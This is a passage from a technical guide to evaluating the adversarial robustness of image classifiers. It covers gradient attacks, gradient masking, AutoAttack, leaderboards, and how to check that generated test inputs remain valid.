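Croce and Hein later measured accuracy under attack at 88.50% for the MNIST network and 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is not exact, because the copies they tested had slightly different accuracies on unaltered images, but the original figures were only one or two points too high, a much smaller error than in some other published figures.

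### Causes of a false pass

If an attack stops too early, its loss is still rising at the last step, and doubling the number of steps produces more errors. Durgule plotted the loss to check for this and found that it levelled off before the 20th step at both epsilons. A level loss is necessary but not sufficient to show that the search has finished. In Croce and Hein's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size soon levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD eventually reached, even when PGD had 1,000 steps. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

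Steps can also be too small to reach the limit. The simplest check is to compare the step size times the number of steps with 2ε. Measuring the largest pixel change in the finished images is less informative, because a random start already moves at least one of several hundred pixels almost to the limit, even if the attack then makes no progress.

A tester can check whether one random start is enough by running the attack twice from different starting points and comparing which images the network misclassifies. If the two lists differ, more starts will probably find more errors. Suppose one start in five leads to an error on a particular image. A single run misses that error 80% of the time, but 20 runs all miss it only about 1% of the time.

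A saturated loss is harder to notice, because the attack runs normally and returns an image. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it fell to 41.16% when the attack used a loss based on logits. On another network, accuracy under attack was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit-based loss. A tester can detect the problem by counting zeros in the gradient, or by repeating the attack with all the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's answers, so if the attack then succeeds more often, the original attack was too weak.

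Some networks add random noise to the input or randomly transform it before classifying it. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, and the gradient for the next draw may point in a different direction. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. In their tests, one randomised CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 18.2%, compared with the 40.8% originally reported.

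Randomness also makes a single successful attack unreliable, since the network may classify the same image correctly on another run. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy over five runs and left out an attack that produces images on the decision boundary, where a slight variation can undo the error. The original CW attack with κ = 0 has the same weakness.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, is the classic example of a saturated loss. The developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature T, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again with its logits divided by T. The second network is then used without the division.

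During training, the second network compensates for the division by T by making its logits about T times larger. At a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Without the division, logits this large make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero for most images, so an attack that follows this gradient cannot move towards the errors that still exist close to the seed.

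Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke defensive distillation with small changes to the saliency-map attack, which picks influential pixels and turns them fully on or off. The original attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 0.45% of cases on a distilled MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T again before softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Success rose to 96.4%, with an average of 36.4 pixels changed. The modified attack succeeded in 86% of cases on an ordinary network, although they caution that they had adapted it to the distilled one.

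Using logits does not by itself make an attack strong enough. One version of the saliency-map attack used them and also failed, because it gives changes in all the logits equal weight. It may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the network would still not predict that class. Distillation enlarges all these values, which makes the error worse. The CW objective avoids the error by comparing the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

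With that objective, Carlini and Wagner found an error for every distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they attacked, under all three of their distance measures. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, though their table shows a little more benefit than that. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 0.17 to 0.36, which is still within the customary limit of 0.5.

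Two further tests support their explanation. In the original evaluation on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which suggested that robustness grew with temperature. Under the L2 version of CW, however, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest error found. Carlini and Wagner also used a high κ to create images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and showed that these images could also fool the distilled network, without using any gradients from it.

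FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits had been divided by T. This failure remained unexplained, since vanishing gradients could not fully account for it.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 many developers were testing their defences with PGD and CW, and some defences appeared to withstand both. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

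The six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, excluding any adversarial training their developers had combined with them. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle offers no robustness either, and that imperfections in the implementation hindered the attack. The new attacks did not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. Both were forms of adversarial training, one of them Mądry and colleagues'.

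Obfuscation took three forms, and each needed its own remedy.

*Shattered gradients* come from operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.63 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1. The derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Athalye and colleagues used the real defence to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If a defence only cleans up the image and returns something close to the original, the approximation can simply return the image unchanged. Using the approximation for the output as well as the gradient made the attack far weaker or useless.

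*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the defence, and averaging over many draws overcomes them.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* typically arise when a defence runs an optimisation loop on every input before classifying it. Backpropagating through hundreds of repeated operations can shrink the gradient to nothing or make it enormous. An attacker can avoid this by searching over a different variable, chosen so that every candidate image already has the form the loop would give it. The attack can then skip the loop when it computes the gradient.

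### A checklist

A tester can detect many of these faults without knowing their cause, because some results are impossible or very unlikely if an attack is working. The first five checks below are based on the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, and the last three on the experiments described above.

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Let every pixel take any valid value | Success on all, or nearly all, images | Broken attack code or useless gradients |
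| Raise epsilon in stages | Accuracy falls or stays level, and never rises | Search gets stuck, or the step size suits only one epsilon |
| Compare one step with many at the same epsilon | Many steps find more errors | Search gets stuck at a poor local maximum |
| Compare a direct attack with images made on another network | The direct attack finds more errors | Gradient masking |
| Try 100,000 random points around images that survived | No errors | The attack misses easy errors |
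| Double the steps and add restarts | Accuracy barely changes | Search ended too early |
| Switch from cross-entropy to a margin loss | Accuracy changes by a few points at most | Saturated loss |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It finds fewer errors | Gradient masking |

The first check works because an attack with no limit on the size of the change can turn any image into any other, and should therefore always succeed. Some implementations fail this check. *AttackBench* set no limit, yet one library's version of an attack that moves along the decision boundary succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 cases under the L-infinity norm.

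The random-sampling check takes 100,000 forward passes per image, so a tester would normally apply it to a small sample of the survivors.

The comparison with transferred images should use the strongest direct attack available. FGSM images made on a different network reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 95.4%, slightly lower than the 95.6% from direct FGSM, but direct PGD reduced it to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, the gap was wide even with 7 steps of PGD. The direct attack left 50.0% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for images from an independently trained copy and 86.0% for images from a copy without adversarial training.

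A defence that fails a check may still be useful. On all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's main results, a search without gradients lowered accuracy at least as much as every gradient attack. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. The network is still robust, but using gradient attacks alone would overstate its accuracy by about two points. Passing every check also does not prove that an attack is strong, since Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their signs of masked gradients may not cover every case.

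### AutoAttack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published detailed guidelines for evaluations in 2019. Croce and Hein found that even papers which tried to follow them could end up with misleading results, and blamed the need to tune attacks afresh for each defence. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
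| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct class, within epsilon | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a scaled margin loss | Targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, within epsilon | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of those nine classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's scores | 5,000 queries |

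An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. The attacks fail in different circumstances, so one can make up for another. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.28% on unaltered images and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the other loss, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%, because Auto-PGD succeeded on some images where Square Attack had failed.

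Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. That network's original paper had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, a total of 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together take at most 1,900.

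The targeted version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was always within 12 points of the best single attack, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fell as far as 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. Using only PGD with cross-entropy therefore carries the largest risk of a badly wrong result.

AutoAttack replaced plain PGD as the standard for benchmarks largely because it leaves users few settings to choose. When researchers pick their own steps, restarts and loss for each paper, a difference in measured robustness between two networks may be due to the attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

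### The public leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks, and accepts only defences that suit a fixed set of attacks. Croce and colleagues require that a network generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time and not run an optimisation loop. These conditions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. A defence that doesn't meet the conditions needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks on networks it already lists, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

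In July 2026 *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 20 at an L2 limit of 0.5. It also counted 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet under L-infinity. The accompanying software library offers a smaller selection. Croce and colleagues' list of that selection includes these results:

| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Unaltered images | AutoAttack or lower |
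|---|---|---|---|
| First place | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Second place | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| First place | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

About half the L-infinity networks on the list score below 58%. The top network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. *VanillaBench* found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024, so the top network may have kept its place partly because newer networks haven't been submitted. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses the benchmark and treats accuracy under attack as the main measure for comparing networks.

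Comparable figures require the full set of attacks and enough images. A demonstration by Croce and colleagues uses only 50 images, and the network classifies 46 of them correctly. Ordinary PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fools the network on 19 of the 46, and a second run with another loss fools it on one more, which leaves 26 images, or 52%. The same network's robust accuracy on the full test set is 59.53%. With 50 images, chance can shift the result by about 14 points either way at 95% confidence. Shortcuts are safer with a larger sample. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and three attacks, and its figures were only about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's.

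### Comparing and automating attacks

Recent research has tried to strengthen attacks and reduce the computation and manual tuning they need. *AttackBench*, revised in 2025, found that none of its top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and that nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its length did not determine the step size. No attack was best on every image, which supports combining several.

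The benchmark also shows how a default setting can mislead. The library version of Auto-PGD that scored only 26% on L1 attacks made five random starts by default, while the original made one. The extra starts used up the benchmark's fixed budget before the search could try smaller limits. Restarts usually strengthen an attack, so the low score partly reflects that budget. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original code was weaker, scoring 39.1% against 97% for a library version that used a different loss by default.

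AutoAttack is no longer the strongest or most efficient attack for every network. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily allows perturbations larger than epsilon, then brings them back within it, which can help the search get past a poor local maximum. On 105 robust networks, it found more errors than AutoAttack with 38.3 times less forward computation and 15.9 times less backward computation. Talluri cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That attack addresses a form of masking in which one of the two logits in a margin loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search.

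Talluri also cites evidence that masking still affects methods in current use. TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can cause it with some training settings. Diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator cleans each input before the network classifies it, appeared robust until researchers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Both faults resemble those found in 2018.

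Automated tools can search for better attack settings or look for signs of masking. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used an algorithm to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components. Talluri's tool, Auto-ART, screens a network for masked gradients before running attacks that need more computation. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool misses masked gradients, which is the error that leads to a false pass.

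*ARMOR* (2026) gives the tuning to AI agents. One agent reads the history of earlier attempts and proposes new settings for each attack, including the constant c and the learning rate for CW. Another checks for stalled progress and can strengthen the attack, up to a cap on epsilon. For a robustness test, that cap has to equal the epsilon in the test plan, or the agents may report errors caused by larger perturbations than the plan allows.

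## Checking that the generated inputs are valid tests

A strong attack with a sensible epsilon can still produce poor tests. Before counting an image as a failure, a tester needs to know whether it belongs to the task, whether it still has the seed's label, and whether the network could meet something like it in use. An image can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as three changes to a handwritten 5 show:

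| Change to the image | Belongs to the task | Still a 5 | Could occur in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grey speckle on the black background | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, if the scanner cleans the background |
| Strokes redrawn as a neat 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brightness raised until everything is white | No | No | Yes, if the scanner can overexpose a page |

The borrowed label is wrong for the neat 6, and the white image has no right answer among the ten digits.

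*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A neat 6 is valid by this definition even if the test expects a different digit, so a tester has to check the label separately. The paper also distinguishes validity from realism, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal but still be recognisable. It argues that tiny pixel changes rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions, so tests that use them are better suited to checking security than normal function.

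### Inception Score and FID

Two common measures of realism come from research on image generators. Both pass the images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and give the whole test suite a single score.

The Inception Score (IS) uses the classifier's probabilities:

IS = exp( average over images x of Σ p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) )

The sum runs over the classes y, p(y|x) is the probability of class y for image x, and p(y) is the average of that probability over the suite. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the suite covers many classes. If Inception is certain about two images and puts them in different classes, the score is 2. If it puts both in the same class, or splits its probability for each image equally between the same two classes, the score is 1.

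The formula does not use the correct labels, so an image of a dog that Inception confidently classifies as an aeroplane raises the score as much as one it classifies as a dog.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the suite with real images. It takes 2,048 numbers that Inception computes for each image just before classifying it, and finds their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

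FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

Both measures suit digits poorly. ImageNet has no classes for handwritten digits, so the Inception Score depends on which unrelated objects a 3 or an 8 resembles. The tester also has to enlarge each 28 × 28 grey image and copy it into three colour channels. Replacing Inception with a digit classifier makes more sense, but the tester then can't compare the scores with published ones.

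Small suites also distort these scores. A suite of 100 images cannot have an Inception Score above 100, however good the images are. For FID, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 100 images, so even a small batch of real photographs gets a high FID. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) measured an FID of 58.0 for unaltered photographs against the ImageNet validation set, while some adversarial images from a diffusion model scored better, at 48.5. The generated images are hardly more realistic than real photographs, so the choice and number of images must also affect the score.

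FID can still help to tune a generator. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) ran their generator at nine learning-rate settings and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between FID and people's ratings of realism. They conclude that FID can replace human ratings when choosing settings. The result comes from one generator, with 20 images per setting, so it does not support comparing FID across generators or datasets. FID also gives one score for a whole test suite, so it cannot identify which images to discard.

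### Checks that use a model of the training data

A tester can judge images one at a time by training a generative model on the same data as the classifier. The usual choice is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that list. The VAE learns to rebuild its training images well and usually does worse on images unlike them, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid input.

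Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a decoder that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. The score is the probability of the actual image under those predictions. Leaving out a constant, each pixel x adds this to the logarithm of the score:

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² − log σ

Suppose the decoder predicts a black background pixel with μ = 0 and σ = 0.05. If PGD raises that pixel to 0.1, its log density falls by 0.01 / 0.005 = 2. The same change to 600 such pixels lowers the image's total log density by 1,200. The check may therefore reject a digit that people can easily read.

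To set the threshold for MNIST, Dola and colleagues scored real digits and images of clothing, then chose the value that best separated the two sets. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of clothing. SelfOracle, another VAE-based check, fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training data alone, and the tester chooses how many training images it may wrongly reject.

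These checks do not work on every dataset. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, so Dola and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of their main tests.

They applied their check to three generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to an image, and DeepConcolic, which combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis. On eight networks for MNIST and SVHN, the check rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. The rejection rate for DeepXplore depended on how it changed the image. On MNIST, the check rejected over 90% of its images with a patch of random pixels, but under 1% of those with small blacked-out squares.

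The rejection rate also depended on the model behind the check. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, which computes an image's probability directly, the results for DLFuzz changed greatly:

| DLFuzz tests | Rejected with VAE | Rejected with PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | 36–46% | 100% |
| MNIST, fourth network | under 1% | 100% |
| SVHN, four networks | 9–20% | over 60% |

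Both models had separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. But clothing is easy to distinguish from digits, so a threshold that excludes coats and shoes is of little help in deciding which slightly noisy digits to accept as valid.

### Coverage of valid and invalid tests

Dola and colleagues then compared the coverage of the tests their VAE accepted and rejected, using four criteria (NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC). In 72% of the 96 combinations of network, generator and criterion, the rejected tests had at least as much coverage as the accepted ones.

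A third of those combinations involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests to compare. In 38 of the other 64 (59%), the rejected tests matched or exceeded the accepted ones, including five ties at zero. The accepted and rejected sets also differed in size, which affects coverage.

On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons in this count, 100 DeepXplore tests accepted as valid activated 36 neurons, and 100 rejected as invalid activated 35. The two sets together activated 42, so adding the rejected tests raised coverage. Another 100 accepted tests might have raised it too, but the similar counts show that neuron coverage did not distinguish accepted tests from rejected ones. A tester who keeps every input that raises coverage may therefore collect invalid inputs. This fits Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that pursuing coverage can make tests less natural.

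Adding the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. But the same VAE was also used to check the results, so some of the gain may come from invalid images that it wrongly accepted. Independent human labels would show whether this happened.

### Automatic checks against human judgement

Riccio and Tonella made that comparison for five generators, with 220 people recruited online. Each generator produced 100 failing images of a 5 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and four of them produced 20 failing images of a pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged every image, choosing a class or saying that none applied, and the researchers dropped images if the two disagreed about their validity.

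The table shows some of the results as percentages. DAIV is Dola and colleagues' check. Sinvad changes an image's compressed form inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws digits as vector graphics. The last column counts only valid images with an agreed label.

| Generator and dataset | Valid, DAIV | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, people | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
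| DLFuzz, SVHN | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| Sinvad, MNIST | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |

Of these, DLFuzz is the most similar to CW and PGD because it adds slight noise to a seed. Whenever people agreed about one of its MNIST images, they accepted it as valid, but DAIV rejected most of these images. Dola and colleagues' average of 42% therefore probably overstates how many tests people would reject, at least for noisy digits.

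Sinvad's house numbers, by contrast, looked real to people and passed both checks, but only 9% still showed a 5. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. Some of the label changes may come from the seeds, since house-number photographs are blurry and often include neighbouring digits. The surveys did not ask people to label the unaltered seeds, so we can't tell how many of the changes came from the seeds and how many from the generators.

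Riccio and Tonella report that the automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. But a check that accepted every image would have done better, agreeing 90% of the time, because people accepted 819 of the 914 images whose validity they agreed on.

Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of those were DeepJanus house numbers, but the checks rejected nearly all images in that group, valid or not. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle none. Neither check caught any of the 19 invalid MNIST digits. Some DeepXplore digits had become almost entirely white or black, and a VAE may rebuild a blank image easily. A VAE score can help a tester choose images to inspect, but these results do not justify using it as the only filter.

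### Tests from diffusion models

Newer generators produce images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that searching the compressed space of a generative model typically gives tests closer to the training data than changing pixels does. This makes the tests more realistic, but Sinvad's results show that the label can still change.

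Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network, and a diffusion model. They used the same search procedure with each and had two people judge every failing image. The table counts the failures that both people found valid and that kept their label, out of all failures, at the larger of two search steps:

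| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures on photographs and the fewest on digits. Even for teddy bears, nearly half its failures were unusable. Counting failures alone would not have shown this, because every diffusion search in the table ended in a misclassification.

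Weissl and colleagues' newer method adjusts a diffusion model separately for each test. It caused the intended error every time on ImageNet, and 20 raters judged that 78.7% of the images kept their class, compared with 46.3% and 28.7% for two earlier generators. Agreement among the raters was only fair.

*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with people correctly classifying 99.7% of 300 images drawn at random from all the output of its diffusion-based generator. That sample includes images the network classified correctly, and invalid images can be rare in a test suite overall but common among its failures. In a separate check of 100 images the network had misclassified, people could still classify most of them.

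None of these comparisons included CW or PGD. As a rough reference point, by Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, about 28% of the images that fooled their robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 were invalid. The networks, images and questions differ too much between the studies to show whether diffusion or PGD preserves labels better.

Collins and colleagues compared the success rates of PGD and several diffusion attacks. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, PGD succeeded on 99.4% of images and their own method on 99.3%. When they gave the same images to nine networks, including ResNet-50, the average success rate was 17.6% for PGD and 68.2% for their method. The higher rate could mean that the networks share a weakness, or that some images no longer show the intended class. They say that visible flaws inflated the success rate in one setting. They report no Inception Score or FID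 for PGD because they consider its changes imperceptible.

That assumption needs checking for any attack. *SCOOTER* (2025) had people evaluate attacks with no epsilon bound, many of which their developers had called imperceptible. People generally noticed diffusion-based changes less than changes to colour, though not always.

### Inputs with rules

A small change to a credit record can produce a record that could not exist, whereas an image with slightly altered pixels is still an image. Suppose an interest-free loan of 12,000 is repaid over 24 months, so the monthly payment must be 500. A PGD step might change these values to 12,100, 23.6 and 490. A loan cannot run for 23.6 months, and 490 is not the correct payment for the other two values. Similarly, if a renter's housing status is stored as two numbers, 1 for "rents" and 0 for "owns", the step might change them to 0.9 and 0.1.

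*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) states that PGD's formulation does not handle constraints. The original CW objective does not handle them either, since it contains only a distance and a penalty on the logits.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes a way to repair records. A checker turns each rule into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If a must not exceed b, for example, the penalty could be max(0, a − b). The attack rounds whole-number fields back towards the seed and recomputes fields that depend on others. In the loan example, 23.6 becomes 24 and the payment becomes 12,100 / 24 = 504.17. The tester must then run the network again, because the repair may have removed the error.

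*CaFA* (2025) measured how often the outputs of attacks on tabular data satisfy rules inferred from examples. On a dataset of phishing websites, only 3.3% of PGD's outputs satisfied the rules when the attack had no access to them. A version of PGD adapted to tables reached 54.9%. On two other datasets, plain PGD reached 54.3% and 24.5%.

Enforcing the rules made all the outputs comply. The share of phishing records that both obeyed the rules and fooled the network rose from 3.3% to 67.1%. On the dataset where PGD had reached 54.3%, this share fell to 26.9%, probably because enforcing the rules undid some of the network's errors. Inferred rules can be wrong, so an expert should confirm them before a tester discards records that break them.

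The size of violations does not show how often they occur. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) adds up the squared violations of six rules and reports 29.9 for PGD. One badly broken rule or several moderately broken ones could produce that number, so we can't tell from it how many records were usable.

Gradient attacks on text can also produce invalid tests. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and a gradient step usually produces a list that matches no real word. Replacing it with the nearest real word can reverse the sentence's meaning, because words such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and often have similar lists. Checking spelling and grammar won't catch that change, so someone needs to read the sentence.

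### From raw failures to a corrected count

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, finds that recent studies use both automated measures and manual inspection to check inputs. A tester can combine them as follows:

1. **Filter the suite.** Reload the saved inputs and remove any that exceed epsilon, break a known rule or no longer cause an error.
2. **Have people label a sample of the failures.** Draw it at random and follow the same procedure as for checking labels at a proposed epsilon. Two people should label each image without seeing the network's answer, and "cannot tell" should be among the options.
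3. **Report the rejection rate.** Give the sample size and separate the reasons: outside the task, changed label, or no agreement between raters.
4. **Recompute the results.** Correct the failure count and, if the study uses coverage, measure it again without the rejected inputs.

Suppose an attack on 1,000 correctly classified seeds produces 400 failures, and the filter removes 20. Raters reject 12 of 100 images drawn from the remaining 380. The estimated number of valid failures is 380 × 0.88, or about 334. The 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 7% to 20%, which gives a range of 305 to 353 valid failures. If the raters also misread 4 of 100 unaltered seeds, the attack caused only some of the rejections.

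Ghobari, Amini and colleagues reduce the work of labelling a large suite by training a classifier on a hand-labelled sample (*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, 2025). The classifier uses 13 measures of how much each image differs from its original, and a person labels the cases it is uncertain about. They tested it on photographs of power equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 images were valid, partly because some changes hid or introduced defects that only experts could recognise.

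The method reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the images. That figure includes the hand-labelled images as correct, so about 5% of the automatic decisions were wrong. On altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% to reach the same accuracy. A classifier trained on snow and fog may also misjudge PGD noise, so the hand-labelled sample has to come from the suite under test.

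The corrected success rate depends on whether the tester keeps the seeds whose generated images were rejected. In the example with 334 valid failures, the rate is 33.4% if all 1,000 seeds stay in the total and 35.8% if the tester drops the 66 seeds with invalid failures. Keeping those seeds counts them as passes, which may overstate the network's robustness, so the tester can attack them again with a smaller epsilon before deciding whether to drop them.

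## Testing whether higher neuron coverage makes a better suite

DeepXplore and several later generators aim for high neuron coverage, on the reasoning that a suite that activates more neurons exercises more of the network's behaviour and so finds more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by altering CW and PGD to optimise for coverage as well. They generated 2,095 suites, checked whether those with higher coverage were better, and concluded that higher coverage makes suites worse. Their data are good evidence that higher coverage does not reliably improve suites, but weaker evidence that it harms them.

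### An attack that also raises coverage

Each suite started as 100 randomly chosen seed images, with every class equally represented. The eight networks ranged from 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predicted a car's steering angle from images of the road.

CW and PGD barely change neuron coverage by themselves, so the researchers added a term that spreads activation across the neurons of a layer. With it, the CW objective becomes:

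minimise α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ D(outₗ(x + δ), U)

while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

- The first part penalises the network h for still giving the correct label y. The constant α sets its weight, as c does in the original attack.
- The second part is the largest change to any pixel.
- The third part is new. For each targeted layer l, D measures how far the neurons' outputs are from U, a uniform distribution in which all are equal. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for equal outputs and grows as a few neurons come to dominate. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much this matters.

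PGD maximises its loss, so there the new term has to be subtracted.

In the five-neuron example used earlier to explain neuron coverage, input A produced outputs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. As shares of their total, these outputs have a divergence of 0.24 from a uniform distribution. After rescaling, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 is 60%. If a perturbation evens out the original outputs to 3, 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5, the divergence drops to 0.01. The rescaled outputs are then 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1, and coverage at the same threshold rises to 80%. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage is 20% both before and after the perturbation.

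Harel-Canada's 2019 thesis, an earlier version of the study with 1,623 suites, explains why the objective doesn't contain coverage itself. Measuring coverage took 1 to 94 seconds, depending on the network, which is too slow to repeat at every step of attacks that run for thousands of iterations. A count of neurons above a threshold would also give the attack no useful gradient.

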